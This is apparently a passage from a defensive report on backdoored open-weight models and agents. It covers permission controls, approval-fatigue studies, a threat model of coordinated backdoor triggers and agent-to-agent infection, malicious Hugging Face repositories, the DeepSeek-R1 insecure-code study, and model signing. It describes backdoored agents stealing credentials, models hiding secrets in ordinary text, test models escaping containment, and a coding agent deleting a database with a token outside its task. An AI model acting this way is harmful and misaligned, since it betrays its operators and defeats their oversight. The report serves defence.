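Credentials can also stay outside the model's context, the text it can read. The model requests an action, and the surrounding software adds the password when it carries out the request. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes Anthropic's argument that nobody can exfiltrate credentials that never enter the sandbox. Keeping credentials out would have left the agent in *SilentCall* with none to upload. However, the model can still misuse a service that the software logs in to on its behalf.

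Matsuoka recommends a tool broker that checks every call against fixed rules about the operation, destination, arguments, volume and rate. The broker could let an agent read customer records but not change them, or place orders up to a daily spending limit. It has to be outside the model, because an instruction in the system prompt does not constrain a model trained to disobey it.

Writing such rules requires knowing what each tool can do, which a tool's name may not reveal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as deleting and spending. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly blocked 4% of those that did not. These descriptions were ordinary, but a malicious tool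 could come with a misleading one. A company would be safer classifying its most powerful tools by hand.

| Control | Harm it blocks | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Theft or deletion of data that only the user's account can reach | Misuse of anything the agent's own account can reach |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Use of a stolen credential later or on other systems | Misuse during the task |
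| Credentials outside the model's context | Theft of the credentials | Misuse of the services they open |
| Read-only access | Deletion and alteration | Theft, if the agent has a way to send data out |
| Per-tool permissions | Forbidden operations and recipients | Harm through a permitted operation |
| Spending and rate limits | Large purchases, bulk deletion and mass email | A single small action, such as Kaplan's email |
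| Human approval | Harm that the reviewer recognises | Harm that looks routine |
| Backups the agent cannot alter | Permanent loss of data | Theft, and damage that goes unnoticed until the good copies expire |

Most access controls, like sandboxes, don't stop insecure code, but a company can deny an agent permission to add code to the finished product without a review.

### What people notice when they approve actions

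Companies ask for human approval when an action is hard to reverse and no fixed rule can settle whether it is legitimate. Under guidance from CISA and its partners, the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, CyberScoop reports. This matters because a backdoored model could have learned not to ask for approval.

Users often fail to reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that Pallakonda and colleagues described. But fatigue explains only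 part of the problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

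Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The difference between prompts and plans may also mean that people judge better when the agent asks less often and about something they understand. Reviewing plans would still do little against a backdoor, because the model could leave the payload out of its plan.

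Some users turn off manual approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

Better prompts help to some extent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

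Eighty volunteers were each asked to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, and each received one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
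| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two rows differ by only ten unsafe approvals out of 120, and Hossain and colleagues' 95% interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took about twice as long as with the plain one. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and extra review time delays legitimate tasks.

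Setting rules in advance could reduce the number of approval prompts, but Yan found that people seldom set firm rules. In her study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, for example by reading private messages. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven, compared with about 40% for people who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action.

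Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules sent them to review. Their 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 such actions. Participants could not lose real money or data in the simulation, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, so the study doesn't measure how often people would approve a theft. It does suggest that a company should set firm prohibitions itself.

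NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of actions that are forbidden even if the user approves them, while letting the agent work freely on most files in its own workspace. Most other actions would need fresh approval every time, because a remembered approval for a legitimate action could later cover a harmful one. Asking every time makes approval fatigue worse unless the other rules keep such requests rare.

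### Backups the agent cannot alter

An incident in April 2026 illustrates the danger of giving an agent authority over both data and backups, though it involved no known backdoor. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said that a single request from a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database.

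The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that deletions made through its website took effect after 48 hours, while those requested by software were immediate and irreversible. Railway now delays both by 48 hours.

A backdoored model with that token could have sent the same request. The request would have failed if the token had lacked permission to delete storage, and even if it had succeeded, a backup under a separate account would have survived. A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices in time and the agent cannot shorten it. Matsuoka advises keeping backup accounts out of agents' reach, preventing agents from changing how long backups are kept, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

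Restoring the data does not remove the backdoor. If the trigger is the year, as in *SilentCall*, the trigger will still be present when the company reconnects the model, so the company should first replace the model or reduce its permissions.

### Conditions for large-scale damage

Kaplan's model steals from one company. In August 2026, Matsuoka analysed what it would take for agents with the same hidden rule to destroy data in many places at once. He calls this hypothetical scenario "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army against its leaders. Six conditions have to hold together:

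| Condition | Meaning | How a defender might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Agents contain a hidden harmful rule | Replace the affected model or clean the agent's memory |
| D | The rule survives until someone activates it | Rebuild stored memory and settings from trusted records |
| T | A trigger activates the rule | Keep the trigger away from the agents |
| A | The agents have authority to carry out the harmful action | Check permissions outside the model |
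| W | That authority covers important data or systems | Use read-only access and separate accounts |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage | Isolate affected agents and protect backups |

The rule and its trigger also have to reach enough agents. One route is a widely used model that already contains the rule (R_I), followed by a trigger that reaches many copies (R_T). Another is to plant the rule in agents' memory after release (R_S) and send the trigger later. Agents could also infect one another (R_P). With ∨ meaning "or", Matsuoka's three paths amount to

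I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P].

He then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of conditions whose removal breaks every path. Each of the six conditions in the table is a cut set by itself, because all three paths depend on it. A defender who cannot remove any of them can instead block both the spread of triggers and infection between agents, {R_T, R_P}, or block all three ways of spreading the rule, {R_I, R_S, R_P}. Scanning models before release addresses only R_I, so it leaves the other two paths open.

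Some of these cut sets are much easier to achieve than others, although the logic treats them as equivalent. A defender can set up permission checks, read-only storage and protected backups without knowing anything about the backdoor. Blocking the spread of triggers would fail against the backdoor in *SilentCall*, because its trigger is the new year, which doesn't have to arrive in a message. The result also assumes that the permission checks cover every route to the data, including scripts and background programs as well as the agent's official tools.

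Protected backups prevent lasting, widespread data loss but do not stop the first deletions. They also do not help against theft, which Matsuoka analyses separately.

### How isolation affects spread between agents

The R_P path depends on whether agents infect others faster than defenders remove the infection. Matsuoka illustrates this with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write to shared memory or send messages, while more isolated agents use some of what the networked ones produce. The table gives the average number of new, lasting infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it. Matsuoka chose all these numbers for illustration and measured none of them.

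| Source of infection | New infections in networked agents | New infections in isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked agent, before controls | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated agent, before controls | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Networked agent, with controls | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated agent, with controls | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Before the controls, each infected agent causes fewer than one new infection in its own class, so neither class could sustain an infection by itself. But infections also pass between the classes, so the outbreak grows. If 100 networked agents were infected at first, the next three generations would contain about 115, 126 and 138 newly infected agents across both classes.

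The spectral radius, ρ, is the factor by which each generation eventually multiplies. An infection tends to grow if ρ is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Let a and d be the infection rates within the two classes, and b and c the rates between them. Then

ρ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2.

This gives 1.092 before the controls and 0.381 with them. The controls isolate messages, quarantine imported material, stop agents from changing their own start-up settings and remove infected agents sooner. With these controls, the same 100 infections would lead to about 43, 17 and 6 new ones.

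The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The starting value of ρ is only 9% above the threshold, so reducing every rate by 10% would bring it to 0.98. Halving only the rate from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to 0.20, would bring it to 0.96. The example shows that connections between groups can sustain an infection that would die out within either group alone, but it does not establish that real agents would sustain one, or how much these controls would reduce the spread in practice.

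Some experimental evidence suggests that preventing lasting changes can work. Matsuoka describes *AgentWorm*, a study in an isolated test network where a message could alter an agent's start-up settings and then spread to other agents. A sandbox that blocked those changes stopped the complete chain of infection in every test. The most specific written warning to the agents only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

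The spread calculation does not cover a backdoored model that many companies have already downloaded. Every copy contains the backdoor from the start, so isolating agents from one another does not remove it. For those companies, limits on each agent's authority matter more than the spectral radius.

### The authority a useful agent keeps

Tight permissions reduce what an agent can accomplish. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and restricts where data can go. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while maintaining its claimed security property. Its protection also depends on a trustworthy plan, and a backdoored model writing the plan could put its payload there.

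Permissions also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A company that tires of this work may grant broad access instead.

Dividing the work can avoid some of the loss. Matsuoka recommends that no single run of an agent have both unrestricted access to secrets and an unrestricted way to send data out. The drug company could use one assistant to analyse confidential results and another, which never sees them, to write to suppliers. This wouldn't work for a task such as sending those results to a research partner, because the assistant needs both the results and a way to send them.

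A rule could restrict that assistant to one partner and one type of document, and a person could approve each message. The assistant could still include a result that the partner should not have, or hide information in the wording. In *TrojanStego*, which Matsuoka cites, fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary text, and a recipient who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. Thirty-two bits hold only about four characters, but a password could leak over several messages. The company can prevent this by not letting the assistant write to outsiders, but then an employee has to write the messages.

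## What has been observed in published models and working systems

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far to study or demonstrate them. Some of the backdoored models are public. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face, and Jane Street published four. These examples show that a hub can distribute a backdoored model, but they are not evidence that anyone has used one to attack a real victim.

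Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels, which help separate demonstrations from real cases. The right-hand column of the table applies his definitions to known examples.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers build an attack and measure it | The poisoned agents in *SilentCall* |
| B | A released model or unmodified system behaves dangerously, but nobody has established intent | A finding that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions certain political topics |
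| C | Someone confirms a malicious file or a real attack outside the laboratory | A fake OpenAI model that installed data-stealing malware |
| D | People suspect an attack without a reproducible observation | A belief that a model has a backdoor because of its country of origin |

Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for the parts of an attack as evidence for the whole. A laboratory may show that a model can hide a harmful rule, and a deployed agent may delete a real database, but neither shows that a hidden rule has ever destroyed anyone's data.

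### Malicious code in model files

The best-documented attacks involve ordinary malicious code in a model's files. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that the software company JFrog scanned new uploads to Hugging Face and, by 2024, had found about 100 models with harmful payloads. The "backdoor" in the title is code that gives an attacker control of the machine that loads the file, and is unrelated to the model's weights. Most of the affected files were in formats used by PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries.

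One of these models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the user's machine. The shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog soon found the same payload, with different addresses, in other models, one of which had a description telling people not to download it. JFrog suspects that researchers made them, but says that responsible researchers do not publish working attacks. Users reported a related model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

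To learn what the attackers wanted, JFrog set up an isolated decoy machine containing fake secrets and connected it to one attacker's server. The connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command. The test showed that the payload worked, but it produced no evidence of theft.

JFrog says its count of 100 excludes false alarms and includes only harmful payloads. It also says most supposedly malicious payloads on the hub come from researchers or people seeking rewards for finding flaws. A typical one opens the calculator on the user's computer. The reverse shells are harder to classify, because a researcher may have written them but they would have given a criminal the same access.

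*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a May 2026 case in which a repository imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a script that downloaded and ran data-stealing malware on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the repository showed more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks that someone inflated the download figure, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims. Hugging Face removed the repository.

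The attack was in a script supplied alongside the model. A search of the weights for hidden behaviour would have missed it, and storing the weights in a safe format would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

### A flaw in a loading option that users trusted

PyTorch's "weights_only" option is meant to stop a model file from running code when someone loads it, and the documentation described loading with this option as safe. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering that a malicious file could run commands even with this option on.

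OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, and the developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. A company that had followed the documentation could still have been vulnerable, so it makes sense to load unfamiliar files inside a sandbox even when the loading software is supposed to ignore code.

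Severity measures how much damage an attack could do, not whether one has happened. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a low estimated probability of exploitation, 1.2%, and indicates that it is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, though that list would not reflect attacks nobody noticed.

### What the hub scanners count

Published counts of unsafe models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of several hundred. The largest comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which describes the security company's partnership with Hugging Face that began in October 2024. The newest comes from JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, published in May 2026.

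| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early scan | Models that could run arbitrary code when loaded or used | 3,354 of more than 400,000 |
| JFrog, 2024 | Models with harmful payloads | About 100 |
| Protect AI, to 1 April 2025 | Models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 51,700, after scanning 1.41 million repositories |
| JFrog, 2026 | Models with live payloads, such as reverse shells and code that steals credentials | 495 |

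The figures differ mostly because Protect AI and JFrog use different definitions. Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. JFrog counts only models whose payloads it considers malicious. A cautious buyer who doesn't need code in a model file could sensibly reject everything on Protect AI's list, but JFrog's number is a better guide to how many people are attempting attacks.

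JFrog also blames false positives, and claims that its technology has reduced them by 96%. It sells a scanner, so it has an interest in finding fault with other scanners. Scanners also miss unsafe files. In its early scan, Protect AI found that Hugging Face's checks had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models (about 40%) as unsafe.

The increase from 100 to 495 does not show that a model on the hub has become more likely to contain malware. According to JFrog, Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025, 41% more than in 2024. If all 495 malicious models had been among those 1.4 million, they would have made up about one in 2,800. A user's risk could be much lower or higher, depending on whether they download from an established publisher or follow a link to an imitation.

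Attackers also target the add-ons that people install in agents. JFrog found 969 malicious "skills" (packages that give an agent new instructions or abilities) in two public repositories. Installing one could compromise an agent even if its model is clean.

None of these numbers is an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights. Matsuoka notes that malicious code is easier to make reliable than a learned backdoor, and easier for ordinary security tools to find. These differences would lead to more reports of malicious files than of backdoored weights, even if attackers were using both methods.

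### Political topics and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

The most prominent evidence of harmful conditional behaviour in a widely used model concerns DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Companies outside China use Chinese models even for security work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Hugging Face used one in July to fight an autonomous cyberattack because guardrails on US models had hampered its defence.

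CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant political details in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt that described the model as a coding assistant. Some versions named a type of customer, such as a hospital or a bank, and some added a political detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. They sent each model every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

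Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A member of CrowdStrike's staff checked 85 randomly chosen answers, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers behaved similarly and was often more extreme, which suggests that such a bias can pass from one model to another through training data.

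This effect is much weaker than that of the planted backdoors, whose payloads often appear on nearly every triggered request. With 250 answers per system prompt, the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable answers instead of about 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so comparing 120 prompts with the baseline would produce three or four such gaps by chance. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the significant results were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China, as CrowdStrike says they are, but the company does not publish a rate for every prompt.

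The judge is another possible source of error. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But if the judge scored generated code more harshly because it contained political terms, that bias could have created a false difference.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, using a prompt that contained several of the sensitive topics. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but less serious ones. The two requests differed in more than their political content, and CrowdStrike does not say how many times it ran each, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the main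 experiment.

CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. In some cases the model planned the code in detail before refusing. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights. A user would notice this conditional behaviour immediately, whereas insecure code may go unnoticed for years.

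CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, which might then have affected unrelated work. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike has no access to DeepSeek's training records and presents the explanation only as plausible.

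If that explanation is right, no attacker chose the behaviour, so it is not a backdoor. It is closer to the natural trojans that the TrojAI programme found. Either way, a customer who installed the code would face the same risk and need the same security review to find the flaws.

### An unsuccessful replication

Researchers in MATS, an AI safety training programme, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and reported their failure in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tested two of the most prominent triggers and a neutral control prompt.

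| | CrowdStrike | Replication, scored by a language model | Replication, CyberSecEval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt version | 250 | 100 | 282 |
| Scoring | Language model, 1 to 5 | Language model, 1 to 5 | Automatic code analysis |
| Vulnerable code without a trigger | 19% | 85% | Not reported |
| Effect of the triggers | Up to 27.2% vulnerable | No noticeable difference | No noticeable difference |

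Meta and CrowdStrike jointly created CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests. The researchers also tried a simpler judge that answered a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw, and again found no difference. On general programming problems, the model worked normally even when the prompt was strongly hostile to the Chinese government. In one set of problems, it began refusing only when the customer was described as affiliated with a Falun Gong "terrorist group".

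These results weaken CrowdStrike's claim but do not refute it. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about 28% of the time with 100 answers per prompt, and about 64% of the time with 282. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 410 answers per prompt.

The baseline of 85% is a bigger problem, because it leaves little room for a trigger to make the code worse. It also suggests that the two groups were measuring different things. The researchers acknowledge that they had no background in security and may have designed the tasks or the judge's instructions badly. But a commenter with web security experience read some of the answers and agreed that the model was writing insecure code most of the time. CrowdStrike had left out many details needed for an exact replication.

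The effect is therefore unconfirmed. To find out whether it affects its own work, a company would have to compare hundreds of answers with and without the relevant details, because a difference of eight points is too small to detect in a handful of trials. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in the environment where it will be used instead of relying on general benchmarks.

### The missing record of deliberate backdoors

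Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of his full "Order 66" scenario, which runs from a dormant rule to coordinated destruction. Several parts of it have occurred separately, including compromised software distribution, self-spreading software packages and agents that published packages on their own.

His conclusion is narrower than it might seem. He selected sources relevant to particular steps of the scenario and did not attempt an exhaustive survey. The scenario also requires large-scale, coordinated destruction, so a backdoored model that quietly stole files from one company would not have qualified.

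Some descriptions of real incidents are too vague to establish that anyone hid a behaviour in a model's weights and used it against a user. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, from the security vendor TrendAI, lists a 2023 case in which backdoored models spread through vulnerable container registries (online stores of packaged software), but the entry does not name a model, trigger or victim.

A lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence of safety if people usually discovered backdoors. Let r be the probability that a given backdoor leads to a public report. If k published models have backdoors and the discoveries are independent, the probability of no report at all is

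(1 − r)^k.

A backdoored model leads to a report only if the trigger occurs, someone notices the payload, an investigator traces it to the weights, and the victim makes the case public. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of a report would be 1/16, or about 6%. Ten backdoored models would then produce no report about 52% of the time. Someone who had thought it equally likely that there were ten such models or none should, after seeing no report, lower the probability of ten only from 50% to about 34%.

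These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument, and the real value of r is unknown. If r were 50%, the chance of ten backdoored models all going unnoticed would be only about 1 in 1,000, so the lack of reports would be reassuring. But there are reasons to expect r to be low. The trigger may not have occurred yet, and the agent may not mention the payload, as in *SilentCall*. If a company's logs don't show what caused a theft, the company may blame the wrong cause or publish nothing.

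Malicious files are different because a scanner can examine their code before it runs, and companies scan whole hubs for such files. Scanning a hub's weights with a method such as Microsoft's would raise r for the kinds of backdoor it can find, but would provide little information about other kinds.

Deliberate backdoors may also be rare. An attacker who wants passwords can put a script in a fake repository, as someone did in May 2026, without training a model or waiting for a trigger. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for an attacker who expects the victim to scan the files but trust the model, or who wants to stay hidden for a long time. Such an attacker would also be among the least likely to appear in public reports.

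### Failures of containment

In 2026, models under test at several AI laboratories reached real outside systems, in some cases because of misconfigured environments. There were no reports that any of these models had a backdoor, but the cases are a reason not to assume that a sandbox will hold. The laboratories employed specialists and knew they were testing powerful models, so a company with less experience could easily make similar mistakes.

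The cases do not provide a failure rate, which would also require counting the tests in which containment worked. They also do not show that most backdoored models could escape a well-configured sandbox. The payload in *SilentCall* is a fixed command, and the model was not trained to find another route if the network blocked the upload, though a more capable model might look for one.

A company can test its sandbox configuration before it installs an untrusted model by running an ordinary program inside the sandbox. The program should try to read a forbidden file, look up an unapproved domain name and contact an unapproved address, and every attempt should fail. Staff should repeat the test whenever the settings change. This would catch many configuration errors but not an unknown flaw in the sandbox software, so the company should still keep valuable credentials off the machine.

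## Provenance checks and official deployment guidance

Before running a model, a company can check whether the model's files are exactly the ones a particular publisher released. This check requires no knowledge of triggers or payloads and gives a nearly certain answer, but it can't show whether the publisher is honest.

### How a publisher signs a model

The check uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. Finding one by guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77.

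A model usually comes as several files. The publisher calculates the hash H of each one and lists them in a manifest:

M = {(name_1, H(file_1)), …, (name_n, H(file_n))}.

The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key and releases the files, the manifest and the signature together. The user needs the matching public key from a source that the download site does not control. The user confirms with this key that the signature matches the manifest, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

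A hash alone gives less protection than a signature. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash listed beside it, but can't forge the publisher's signature without the private key.

The manifest has to cover everything the user will load. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, lists configuration files, custom code and deployment instructions among the things a model repository can contain. If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can still change the chat template or add a malicious script.

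The user also needs to check whose signature it is. The people who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 could have signed their malware with their own key. The signature would have been valid, and only users who insisted on OpenAI's key would have noticed the problem.

Signatures are most useful against tampering after release, however small the change. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. If a distributor made such an edit to a signed model, checking the hash would reveal it. Without a trusted hash, a defender would have to search the model for the edit. Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can identify such anomalous edits.

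### How modification breaks the chain

Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation change the weights, so the new file doesn't match the original publisher's signature. Harmless conversions cause this mismatch too, so it is not evidence of an attack. Whoever made the change can sign the new file, but the user then has to trust them as well.

Signed statements can link modified versions of a model to the original. Suppose the original model has hash h_0, a fine-tuned version has hash h_1, and a quantised copy of that version has hash h_2. The fine-tuner signs a statement that h_1 was made from h_0 by a certain procedure, and whoever quantised the model signs a similar statement about h_2 and h_1. A user can trace these statements back to the original publisher's signature on h_0. The signatures show who made each statement but not whether it is true, so a fine-tuner who used poisoned data could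 still claim to have used clean data.

Quantisation is the easiest step to check. The company can download the signed version and convert it itself, so it does not have to trust anyone else's copy. The company can rarely reproduce fine-tuning, because the publisher may not release the data and the same training on different hardware can give slightly different weights. A merged model combines several models, each with its own history. An adapter needs a separate signature from its base model, and even two valid signatures do not show how the adapter and the base behave together.

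Cryptography may eventually replace some of these statements with proofs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on ways for developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing private details. Such a proof could stop a fine-tuner from lying about the procedure, but the training data could still contain poisoned examples that an honest developer overlooked.

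### Tracing a model's ancestry

Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's name identifies who released a model but not necessarily everything the model came from. According to Cisco, for example, NVIDIA documents that it built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights and others from its own or Meta's. A company that excluded models published by Alibaba could therefore still be running weights that Alibaba trained.

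When the documentation is missing, an analyst can look in the model itself for signs of which model it was derived from. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit examines the metadata, the way the model divides text into tokens, and fingerprints calculated from the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cautions that identifying a model's ancestor does not certify the model's behaviour. For example, a backdoored copy of Qwen is still a descendant of Qwen. The paper also cautions that an anomaly alone does not establish origin or malicious intent.

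Developers can also add a watermark, a mark that identifies a model or its output. Unlike a hash, a watermark might survive changes to the file. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evaluations in which output watermarks could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights).

### Proving which model answered through an API

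A user who reaches a model through an API can't hash the model file, so the provider could substitute another model without the user noticing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that addresses this. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a set of weights. It can then produce a proof that those weights generated a given reply, and the user can check the proof without receiving the weights.

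Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The main obstacle is the provider's overhead, which was about 72 times per graphics processor compared with ordinary use of the model.

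At that rate, proving a random 1% of replies would add roughly 70% to the total computation. This could expose a provider that regularly used a cheaper model, but it would do little against an attacker who swapped models only when a trigger appeared. If that happened in one reply in 1,000, the sample would include about one swapped reply for every 100,000 replies served. FlashProve proves only which model answered, so it would not detect a backdoor in the committed weights.

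### Whether users perform the checks

A signature protects only users whose software verifies it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how open-source projects use models, found a recurring gap between loading a model and validating it. Projects also kept adopting vulnerable models after security advisories appeared. These findings do not show how many publishers sign their models, but they suggest that wider signing would achieve little unless loading software checked signatures automatically.

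*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) grades a model's provenance from 0 to 3. The score is 0 if the company does not track provenance, 1 if someone has stated it, 2 if documents support it and 3 if it has a cryptographic signature. A dishonest publisher's signed model could still earn a 3, because the scale measures authenticity. A separate score covers version pinning, which means using one exact version rather than the latest release. The top score requires the company to verify the pinned version too. Pinning would stop a publisher from building trust with a clean model and later replacing it with a poisoned one.

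A company can enforce its rules when someone tries to deploy a model. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that checked a model's bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components, and rejected the model because of its licence, even though it was signed. The same kind of check could reject a model that has an unknown signer or an unapproved base model.

Many institutions leave part of this work to a model catalogue. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* reports that Hugging Face's connection to Microsoft's Azure cloud requires the safetensors format, restricts custom code and scans models before a customer can import them. These measures mainly address malicious code in the files, not backdoors in the weights.

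### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, published on 16 October, Scovetta (2026) announced a white paper by NVIDIA and his employer, Microsoft. The white paper divides the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 more specific types. According to Help Net Security, its advice on tampering is to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

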